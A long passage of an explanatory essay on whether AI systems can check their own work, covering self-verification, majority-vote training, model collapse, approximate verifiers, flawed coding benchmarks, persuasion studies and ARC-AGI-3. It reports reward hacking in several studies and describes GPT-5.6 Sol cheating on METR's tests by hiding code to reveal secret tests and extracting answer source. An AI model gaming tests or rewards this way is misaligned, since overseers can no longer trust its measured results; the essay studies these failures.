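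The researchers also repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion parameters as for those with 72 billion. The worked example shows how this can happen. If the check always gives the same result for the same answer, all 50 answers that passed will pass again, including the 18 wrong ones, because the check has already removed every mistake it can detect. Combining different checks helped somewhat, because they missed different mistakes. For one small model, two checks that gained 5.3 and 2.8 points separately gained 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

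The answers also became less varied. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell, possibly because the models had rejected their rarer correct answers. Yue and colleagues saw a similar decline in models trained with RLVR, so self-checking isn't the only cause.

These models are now old, and Song and colleagues gave them instructions for checking their answers but did not train them to do it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model can check a proof, but the explanation for the trivia results does not depend on a model's age.

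### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People can often recognise a name they couldn't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for the same difference in language models. They also call it a generation-verification gap, but they mean how much better a model is at judging a proposed answer than at producing one, not the accuracy gained by filtering.

To control what the models were trained on, researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten versions of each fact and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one.

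The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. During later training on unrelated facts, they soon lost much of their ability to produce the original answers, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model may therefore be able to recognise a fact it seems to have forgotten.

The third finding is more worrying for self-checking. The researchers changed the answer to each invented fact and trained the models on the new version. Asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to check each answer, they often confirmed both, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. This happens because the models were trained on new sentences stating that something else cures the disease, but none stating that Hoibalbali doesn't. Real updates often fail to rule out the old answer too.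 A report that a company has appointed a new chief executive may not mention the old one, so a model trained on both this report and an earlier one naming the old chief executive could confirm either name.

The researchers couldn't control the training data of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, so they compared subjects that get different amounts of coverage. They asked about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. When a subject had little coverage, the models could neither answer the questions nor judge whether an answer was right. With more coverage they could judge answers but not reliably give them, and with the most coverage they could do both. The models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. When asked which song held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week, they were more likely to accept a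 wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80 per cent of the correct scores that the researchers proposed and rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, filtering them would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. But Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and Song and colleagues' trivia results suggest that the real gain would be much smaller. A wrong score that the model has just given is probably one it rates as plausible, so it is more likely to accept that score than a wrong one that someone else made up. A user who proposes the correct score also supplies information that the model may not have been able to produce.

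More reasoning did not noticeably improve the models' recall or their overall judgement. A second model is not a fully independent check. Although GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90 per cent accurate on closing prices, they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

### Training on a majority vote

A model can also check its answers by comparing them with each other. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used agreement as a reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics attempted each problem 32 times. The training program treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that reached it. The rest of the method was ordinary reinforcement learning.

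A vote among a model's answers can pick the right one even if most of them are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will win almost every vote. As with Branwen's point about truth and error, this fails if one mistake is more common than the right answer, and training then makes that mistake even more common.

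The method worked surprisingly well at first. The model's accuracy roughly doubled on contest problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, its best result matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training on the correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed as the model began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

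This was reward hacking, because the reward depended only on whether the model's answers agreed, and answers that are always the same agree perfectly. Solving the problems also made the answers agree, but after enough training, it was easier to repeat one answer without solving them.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to decide when to stop training by tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, but that is an external test. Training was also stable when the votes came from the original model throughout, rather than from the model being trained. A third method was to train only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers agreed most. This required no known answers, and performance reached about the same level as training on the full set with known answers. The model still hadn't collapsed after three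 passes through the problems.

These experiments used only one model, which already knew a lot of mathematics, but they show that at least some improvement is possible without outside marking. The model learned to give in one attempt the answers it had previously reached by a vote among several attempts.

### Model collapse

Shafayat and colleagues say their model collapsed, but "model collapse" usually refers to a different process, which doesn't require a reward. It can occur when developers train each model in a series on text written by the one before it. Small errors accumulate over the generations and rare material disappears.

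Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain the process with a simple model. Each generation's probabilities are the frequencies in N samples drawn from the generation before. If a fact appears in 1 per cent of texts and N is 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that no sample will contain it. If none does, its probability falls to zero and stays there in every later generation.

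Let V be the chance that two random draws from a generation differ, which is a measure of variety. On average,

V in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × V in this one

With 100 samples, each generation loses 1 per cent of the remaining variety, so about 37 per cent is left after 100 generations. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. A neural network doesn't simply copy frequencies from a list, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, so these numbers don't predict how quickly a language model would deteriorate. But they show that collapse can happen even if each generation is meant to copy the last faithfully.

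Keeping real data prevents this because it restores what the samples lost. If a fraction α of each generation's training material comes from the original human text, the difference between the model and that text is multiplied by 1 − α in every generation. This ignores sampling error. If α is one-tenth, 12 per cent of the original difference remains after 20 generations.

Zenil and colleagues also correct the stronger claim that the share of real data must always stay above some minimum. If the share falls slowly, from a half to a third to a quarter and so on, the difference still shrinks to zero. If it falls as the squares of those fractions, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth, half of the difference never goes away. The result depends on the total correction over all generations. When sampling error is included, the number of samples must also grow fast enough to keep the noise small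 compared with the correction.

Filtering prevents collapse in a different way. A model trained only to copy its predecessor can at best match it, and imperfect copying makes it drift. A filter that passes more right answers than wrong ones pushes each generation towards the right answers, which can outweigh the drift. But it can't restore a right answer that has vanished, so filtered training can still lose variety. Many developers therefore have good reason to keep real data for its variety and filter synthetic data for accuracy.

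### Can a closed system learn about the world?

The most general argument against self-checking comes from information theory. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D the data a model has learned from, B any background knowledge that its designers built in, and Y whatever the model produces. The mutual information I(M; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about M on average. If the model gets no other information about M, the data-processing inequality says that

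I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

No amount of computing can make the output reveal more about the fact than the data and the background knowledge did.

For example, the trace element and the slow cooling explain the foundries' strength records equally well. If the rest of the training text doesn't favour either explanation, D and B contain zero bits about which one is true. A model could propose both, criticise them at length and vote on them many times, but its conclusion would still contain no information about which is true.

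The inequality is a theorem, and Zenil and colleagues don't dispute it. They reply that it limits the total a system can learn, but doesn't measure how much of that a particular system has already worked out. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them may take years of computing. Anyone can then check them by multiplying.

They measure the difference with an example that is easy to picture as a foundry's records. Suppose a list of 1,024 bars marks exactly one as cracked. The full list identifies that bar, which is 10 bits of information. Somebody who has time to read only half of the list will learn 5.5 bits on average. Reading the other half supplies the remaining 4.5 bits, although the list hasn't changed. In general, if the list has n entries and the reader inspects b of them, the information gained is

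log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

A language model's training text is an enormous list of this kind, and the connections between its entries matter too. For example, the strength of an untested alloy might follow from measurements in one journal and a theory in another, even if nobody has combined them. A model could work out the strength and check its reasoning without any new measurement. In mathematics, the axioms and definitions determine which theorems can be proved, so a model never has to observe the world to find a new one.

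The information argument shows that self-checking can't settle every question, but not that AGI requires external tests. This limit matters little if AGI only has to match a well-educated adult. It matters much more if AGI has to make discoveries about the world, because some of them will depend on questions that self-checking can't settle, like the one about the trace element.

Zenil and colleagues add that even when a closed system can produce the right answer, it may have no reliable way to recognise it. If the same model proposes changes and judges them, its scores may rise only because the changes match its own judgments more closely. They distinguish this from working without people. AlphaZero, for example, can play only against itself, but it cannot change the rules that decide who has won.

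In a small experiment testing the idea, learners had to recover hidden mechanisms over 14 rounds. A learner trained on its own output ended with 54 per cent accuracy and recovered 2 per cent of the mechanisms. One given outside verification of randomly chosen cases reached 99 per cent accuracy and recovered 88 per cent. A third, which used its candidate programs to choose which cases to verify, recovered all the mechanisms and took fewer rounds on average.

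The closed learner's failure isn't surprising, because it received no new evidence and the researchers favour methods that search for explicit programs. The more useful result is that all three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so the closed learner's own records would not have shown that it was failing. The majority-vote experiments show that a closed system can still improve for a while if the model starts with abilities it doesn't use consistently.

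### Training a model to check

The newest work trains models to check their own output. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean cannot check. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

DeepSeek first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. It then trained a verifier to predict these scores and describe any errors. A verifier could predict the right score while describing errors that weren't in the proof, so the mathematicians also graded its descriptions, and DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the errors were real.

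The proof writer then had to assess its own work. Leaving out a requirement about format, its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The second part of the score also depended on whether the model's objections to its own proof were sound. A model that wrote a worthless proof could get 0.24 if it correctly explained why the proof failed, but got nothing if it called the proof perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the model did best by finding and fixing its errors before finishing.

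As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier check each new proof many times and then check its own objections. A proof counted as flawed if the verifier confirmed enough of the objections, and as correct if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and it agreed well with the experts in spot checks.

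For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. These results are the best evidence here that a model can learn to check difficult work without a formal checker or a reference answer for the given problem.

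In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier without human grading. A model that can't find the error in a solution can often find it when shown a correct solution. They had an 8-billion-parameter model criticise solutions after showing it the correct ones, then trained a copy to give the same criticism without the correct solution. The copy then criticised new solutions, and the model that wrote them revised them, for up to 20 rounds.

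With an untrained verifier, its scores rose from round to round while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. On the hardest of a set of science questions, the model was right 1.5 per cent of the time with no checking, 2.1 per cent with untrained checking and 21 per cent with trained checking. A larger model of the same family, with 235 billion parameters, scored 8 per cent, but without the repeated criticism that the smaller model received.

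Wu and Raghunathan also trained the model that wrote the solutions to use criticism, which improved its first attempts even with no verifier present. In one comparison on mathematics problems, where further ordinary RLVR had stopped helping, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 per cent. It still reached 29.8 per cent when the model received only its own untrained criticism during this training. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a better verifier, but it did require an answer key, because the training program rewarded the model only for correct final answers.

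Both projects used outside judgement to build a check that could later work without it, much like one of Campbell's vicarious selectors. A verifier trained on the measured strengths of thousands of alloys could probably reject many bad proposals before anybody cast them, but a laboratory would still have to test some unfamiliar alloys to find out how often the verifier was wrong.

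## What happens where no exact verifier exists

A laboratory can measure how often a verifier trained on alloys is wrong, but errors are harder to measure in most professional work. No program can determine whether a lawyer's advice was sound or whether a report left out what the client most needed to know, and experts often disagree about the same piece of work.

When tasks have no exact verifier, developers have two options. They can use an approximate verifier, such as a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a human rater. Or they can train a model on tasks that a program can check and hope that the ability carries over to other tasks.

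### What an approximate verifier is worth

In best-of-N selection, a program generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar worked out how much of the benefit survives when the score is only loosely related to quality. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P its score. Assume that both follow bell curves, rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that their correlation is ρ. Then

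G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is the part of the quality that the score misses. The program chooses by P alone, and Z is independent of P, so the winner's Z is zero on average, just like any other candidate's. That leaves

average quality of the winner = ρ × (average of the highest P among N candidates)

A perfect verifier has ρ = 1, so an approximate one gives a fraction ρ of the perfect verifier's gain. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect verifier picks a candidate that much better than average, while one with ρ = 0.5 picks a candidate only 0.88 standard deviations better.

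Generating more candidates can make up the difference. For large N, the highest score averages about √(2 ln N), so a weak verifier needs N′ candidates, where ρ√(2 ln N′) = √(2 ln N). This gives

N′ = N^(1/ρ²)

The short formula implies that a verifier with ρ = 0.5 needs 16⁴, or 65,536, candidates to match a perfect verifier that has 16. But the formula uses an approximation that is poor for small numbers, since √(2 ln 16) is 2.35 and the true average is 1.77. Solving the equation without the approximation gives between 2,700 and 2,900 candidates, depending on rounding. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted before running their simulations that the short formula would hold at practical sizes, but it overstated the number of candidates needed by a factor of 8 to 24.

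A language model can generate 2,800 alloy recipes with little compute, so a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 could still be very useful. But the number of recipes needed rises quickly as the correlation falls, reaching about 300 million at ρ = 0.3 by the same calculation.

### When more selection makes things worse

In practice, selecting harder with a weak verifier can make the results worse, whereas in this model a weak verifier only slows progress. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration. Measuring the effect with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so the researchers treated one large reward model's judgments as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

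The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N selection, the true gain followed

true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output (the square root of the divergence between the two), and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and more selection past that point lowers it. Because α and β changed smoothly with the reward model's size, Gao and colleagues could predict the height of the peak.

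More data also raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best true gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the trend continued, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The reason for the decline is easiest to see if a judge's score is split up, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

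score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might be toward long answers, or confident ones. The highest-scoring answer is probably good when there are only a few candidates, but when there are thousands, it may be one that exploits the bias to an extreme degree. Reward hacking is the same process during training, where the model learns to produce such answers every time.

Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the decline in a very small setting. Their candidates were short programs built from six operations, and a program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs it handled correctly. A simple statistical model scored the programs by which operations they contained, without running them. As the number of candidates grew to 2,048, choosing by the real tests raised the quality of the chosen program from 0.08 to 0.83. When the choice was based on the statistical model's scores, quality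 peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10.

They then ran a larger version, with about ten billion possible programs and ten predictions registered beforehand. Five predictions passed, one passed in part, three failed, and one turned out to use an invalid criterion. The first failure was the formula for N′. The second was the prediction that a weak verifier would again make quality collapse. Quality only levelled off, and a stronger verifier was still finding better programs at 4,096 candidates. The third was the rule that a verifier with correlation ρ delivers a fraction ρ of the possible gain. A verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered only 0.32 of that gain.

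The rule erred in the other direction when language models judged real code without running it. One judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true results, yet when it chose among 32 candidates, it achieved 74 per cent of the quality that choosing by tests would have. It gave many programs nearly the same score, which lowered the correlation, but it was good at ranking working programs near the top, and selection depends only on the order of the scores. When the researchers used a rank correlation instead of the ordinary one, and the real spread of quality instead of a bell curve, the median error of their predictions fell to 4 per cent.

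Their stronger judge lost little as the number of candidates grew, but the problems were easy for it. They also asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the weaker judge, and most of that code did. But when they searched 32 honest attempts at each problem for the one the judge overrated most, its score exceeded the truth by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selection can therefore exploit a judge's mistakes even when the system makes no attempt to deceive.

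### The run in which true reward fell by 90 per cent

Reddy M and Karmakar used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on short Python problems for 400 steps. The reward came from a statistical model that predicted from features of the code whether it would pass its tests. They fitted this reward model once and then froze it, but they also ran all the code to record whether it actually passed.

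The reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true result climbed to 0.62 at its best and then fell to 0.06, a drop of 90 per cent, as the language model settled on fragments about 17 tokens long. Three other runs differed only in where the reward came from:

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Final true result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, frozen | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Reward model, refitted on a language model's judgements | 0.53 | 0.29 |
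| Reward model, refitted on real test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Real tests on every attempt | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In the two middle runs, the researchers refitted the reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent attempts. Refitting on a small number of real results recovered most of what had been lost with the frozen reward model, and worked better than refitting on the same number of judgements from a language model. This is encouraging for fields where tests are possible but too expensive to run every time.

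The 90 per cent figure may overstate the effect of the frozen reward model, because the run that used real tests throughout also finished below its peak, at 0.46 after reaching 0.69. Each run used one random seed, and the reward model was far cruder than any a company would use. Another registered prediction, that the reward model's error on the tested attempts would warn of growing reward hacking, failed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.06, and the researchers had required at least 0.5. The paper is a small preprint by two people, who did the training on a single consumer computer. It is better evidence that these effects can happen than of how large they are in commercial training.

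### Tests that looked exact

Many tests are less exact than they look, which makes it harder for developers to stick to tasks with exact tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, has 500 tasks from real software projects. A model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

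OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In one task, the tests tried to import a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it used another name. In other tasks, the tests checked for fixes to bugs that the bug reports didn't mention.

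About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the name of a required parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

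OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24 per cent. If OpenAI's estimate is right, models must have passed some of the broken tasks to score above 70 per cent, and not always with a correct repair. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4 per cent of the tasks the main fault was tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's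 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

These faults matter more in training than in a ranking, because a model learns to guess what the tester had in mind when tests reject good repairs, and to stop early when they accept incomplete ones.

A model may also attack the test itself. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

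| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The automatic tests could not have settled the matter, because a successful cheat passes them. Somebody had to read what the model had done and decide whether it counted, and exact tests are supposed to make that kind of human judgement unnecessary.

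### People as verifiers

Human judgement has its own weakness, because people find it hard to tell good arguments from persuasive ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested how persuasive current models are. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and researched them for about eight paid hours. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

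The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

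The participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. By the rule for ρ, developers who used such impressions to select accurate answers would get about a twentieth of the possible benefit. Training a model on these impressions would probably do worse, since it would reward the model for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

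These were members of the public giving an opinion after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the same experiments, the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months. That is reassuring about politics, but a rater gives a mark straight away, before the effect has faded. A doctor marking a medical answer, with time and reference books, should do much better than these participants. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that the preferences of people without expertise cannot certify work of expert quality. Even experts may struggle once models know more than they do.

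The experiment also suggests a partial remedy. The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when its answers were short and delivered slowly, so developers could limit how much a rater has to read at once. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not show that this makes people better at noticing false claims.

### Checklists as rewards

Another remedy is to replace one overall impression of an answer with many small judgements. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model use reference answers to write a rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 points, for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In one version of the method, a second model decides whether an answer meets each point, and the reward is the weight of the points met divided by the weight of all the points. Essential points have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while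 avoiding a listed pitfall is worth 0.9. If a rubric had one point of each kind, an answer that met all but the important one would earn 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

The version that worked best had the judge read the checklist and then give a single mark. The test used part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors. A model trained on a judge's unaided marks scored 23.9 per cent. The score rose to 31.7 when the judge saw a reference answer, to 32.0 when it used a checklist written without a reference answer, and to 35.9 when the checklist was based on one. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowledge that somebody had already written down.

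The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, both marked the answers in training and graded the final results, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write answers that it scores highly. That can't explain a 7 per cent relative gain on a multiple-choice science test, but a later study shows that the concern is serious. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training, then had three stronger models check its decisions. Early in training on medical questions, all three rejected 39 per cent of the points the judge had newly credited. By the end they rejected 65 per cent. The judge's most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer had met only one part of a two-part requirement.

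With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent and did not rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

A good judge doesn't make up for a bad checklist, however. When Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare answers from before and after training, judges using the checklists favoured the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions, while judges without them favoured the original on 78.4 per cent. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which describes the study, the trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the checklists' weight was on things an answer should mention, so longer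 answers scored higher, and a stock line about consulting a doctor could earn credit for safety. Quantity had a similar effect on the people in the persuasion experiment.

### Does ability carry over?

Developers can build a verifier for a new field, such as a reward model for essays or a checklist for medicine. They can also rely on transfer, in which training a model on tasks that programs can grade improves it at tasks that programs can't grade. Amodei is counting on transfer. If it is strong enough, developers won't need a good verifier for every profession.

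The two are easy to confuse because companies usually train on both kinds of task at once. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated them in a small experiment in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, marked against stored answers, and another on ordinary user requests, scored by a reward model.

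| Benchmark, per cent | Before training | Marked mathematics | Scored conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics also improved programming, although the training problems contained almost no programming, and it greatly improved answers to open-ended requests. But these gains were much smaller than those from the reward model. An existing model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many marked questions from a wider range of subjects, didn't close the gap either, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

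More surprisingly, the copy trained on conversation was never shown a correct answer, yet it did about as well at mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics, except on the hardest contest problems. The reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning. Alternatively, a short period of almost any sensible training may bring out abilities that the model already has from pretraining, which fits what Yue and colleagues found about RLVR. If the second explanation is right, we may learn little from this experiment about the much longer training that companies do, where exact marking could matter more.

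A language model also judges the open-ended answers, and the benchmarks count how often it picks the trained model's answer over an older model's. This judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model, which would exaggerate the advantage of training on conversation. The advantage remained after correcting for length and formatting, so longer answers don't fully explain it.

Yin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of reward, marking the mathematics half exactly and using the reward model for the rest. Compared with using the reward model for everything, this raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.0 to 46.5. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites other work in which a mixture of exact marking and checklists beat either alone, so the best combination probably depends on the tasks.

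### The 2025 olympiad and professional work

People often cite the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence of transfer at a larger scale. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, they wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Human mathematicians graded the proofs.

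Writing such proofs would show real transfer if the models had practised only on problems with numerical answers. Neither company published enough about its training to establish this, and Google said that it had given its model a collection of good solutions and extra training on proofs. DeepSeek's model, which reached a similar result, needed a verifier trained on mathematicians' marks. The olympiad is therefore weak evidence that skill at mathematics will carry over to law or management.

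The same distinction matters for writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) improved creative writing by training a model to compare two pieces and then using those comparisons as rewards. *Aligning Autoresearch* added a program that checks features such as sentence length and semicolon use, which moved the model's style closer to that of human writers. Both methods supplied new verifiers, but although the program can check semicolon use exactly, semicolon use hardly matters by itself.

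OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to measuring ordinary professional work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include legal documents, spreadsheets and care plans. OpenAI says experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. When the benchmark appeared in September 2025, reviewers rated the best model's work as good as a professional's or better in just under half of comparisons. Three months later OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2.

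Such rapid progress on work that no program can mark is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only where exact verifiers exist. But it doesn't show that transfer caused the improvement, since companies also train on human ratings and checklists, and GDPval's tasks resemble the work those methods reward. The reviewers judge a finished document without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it, so they could miss a confidently stated mistake in a contract or a care plan. A clearer test of transfer would take two copies of a large model, give each one of the two kinds of training, as Yin and colleagues did with a small model, and have professionals grade the results.

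## Whether current systems test their ideas and revise them

A finished contract or care plan doesn't show whether the model that wrote it tested anything along the way. Researchers have therefore designed tasks in which a system has to find something out by acting, so that they can follow each step. The results range from better than human to almost no success, depending largely on how much of the problem people have set up for the system in advance.

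### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid and offers a few actions. Players get no instructions, so they must discover what the actions do, which object they control and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 for a competition.

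*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs. To set a standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play. The baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that completes the level in a larger number of actions, a, gets this share of the credit:

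(h / a)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25 per cent of the credit. At ten times the baseline, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more. A system that tries everything at random may finish a level and still score almost nothing, so the score depends on how well a system chooses its experiments.

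When ARC Prize released the benchmark, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. In July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent in September, depending on the harness, which is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's actions.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. If it worked out that a button rotated an arm but didn't write this down, it might have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores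 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain from the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Keeping a fuller record seems to have helped Astra more than thinking harder. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, which keeps the fuller record, with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

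ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But people remember their last few moves without writing them down, so the Provider Adapter harness may be the fairer comparison with the human players. With that harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra was still more expensive, as the run cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 a game before bonuses.

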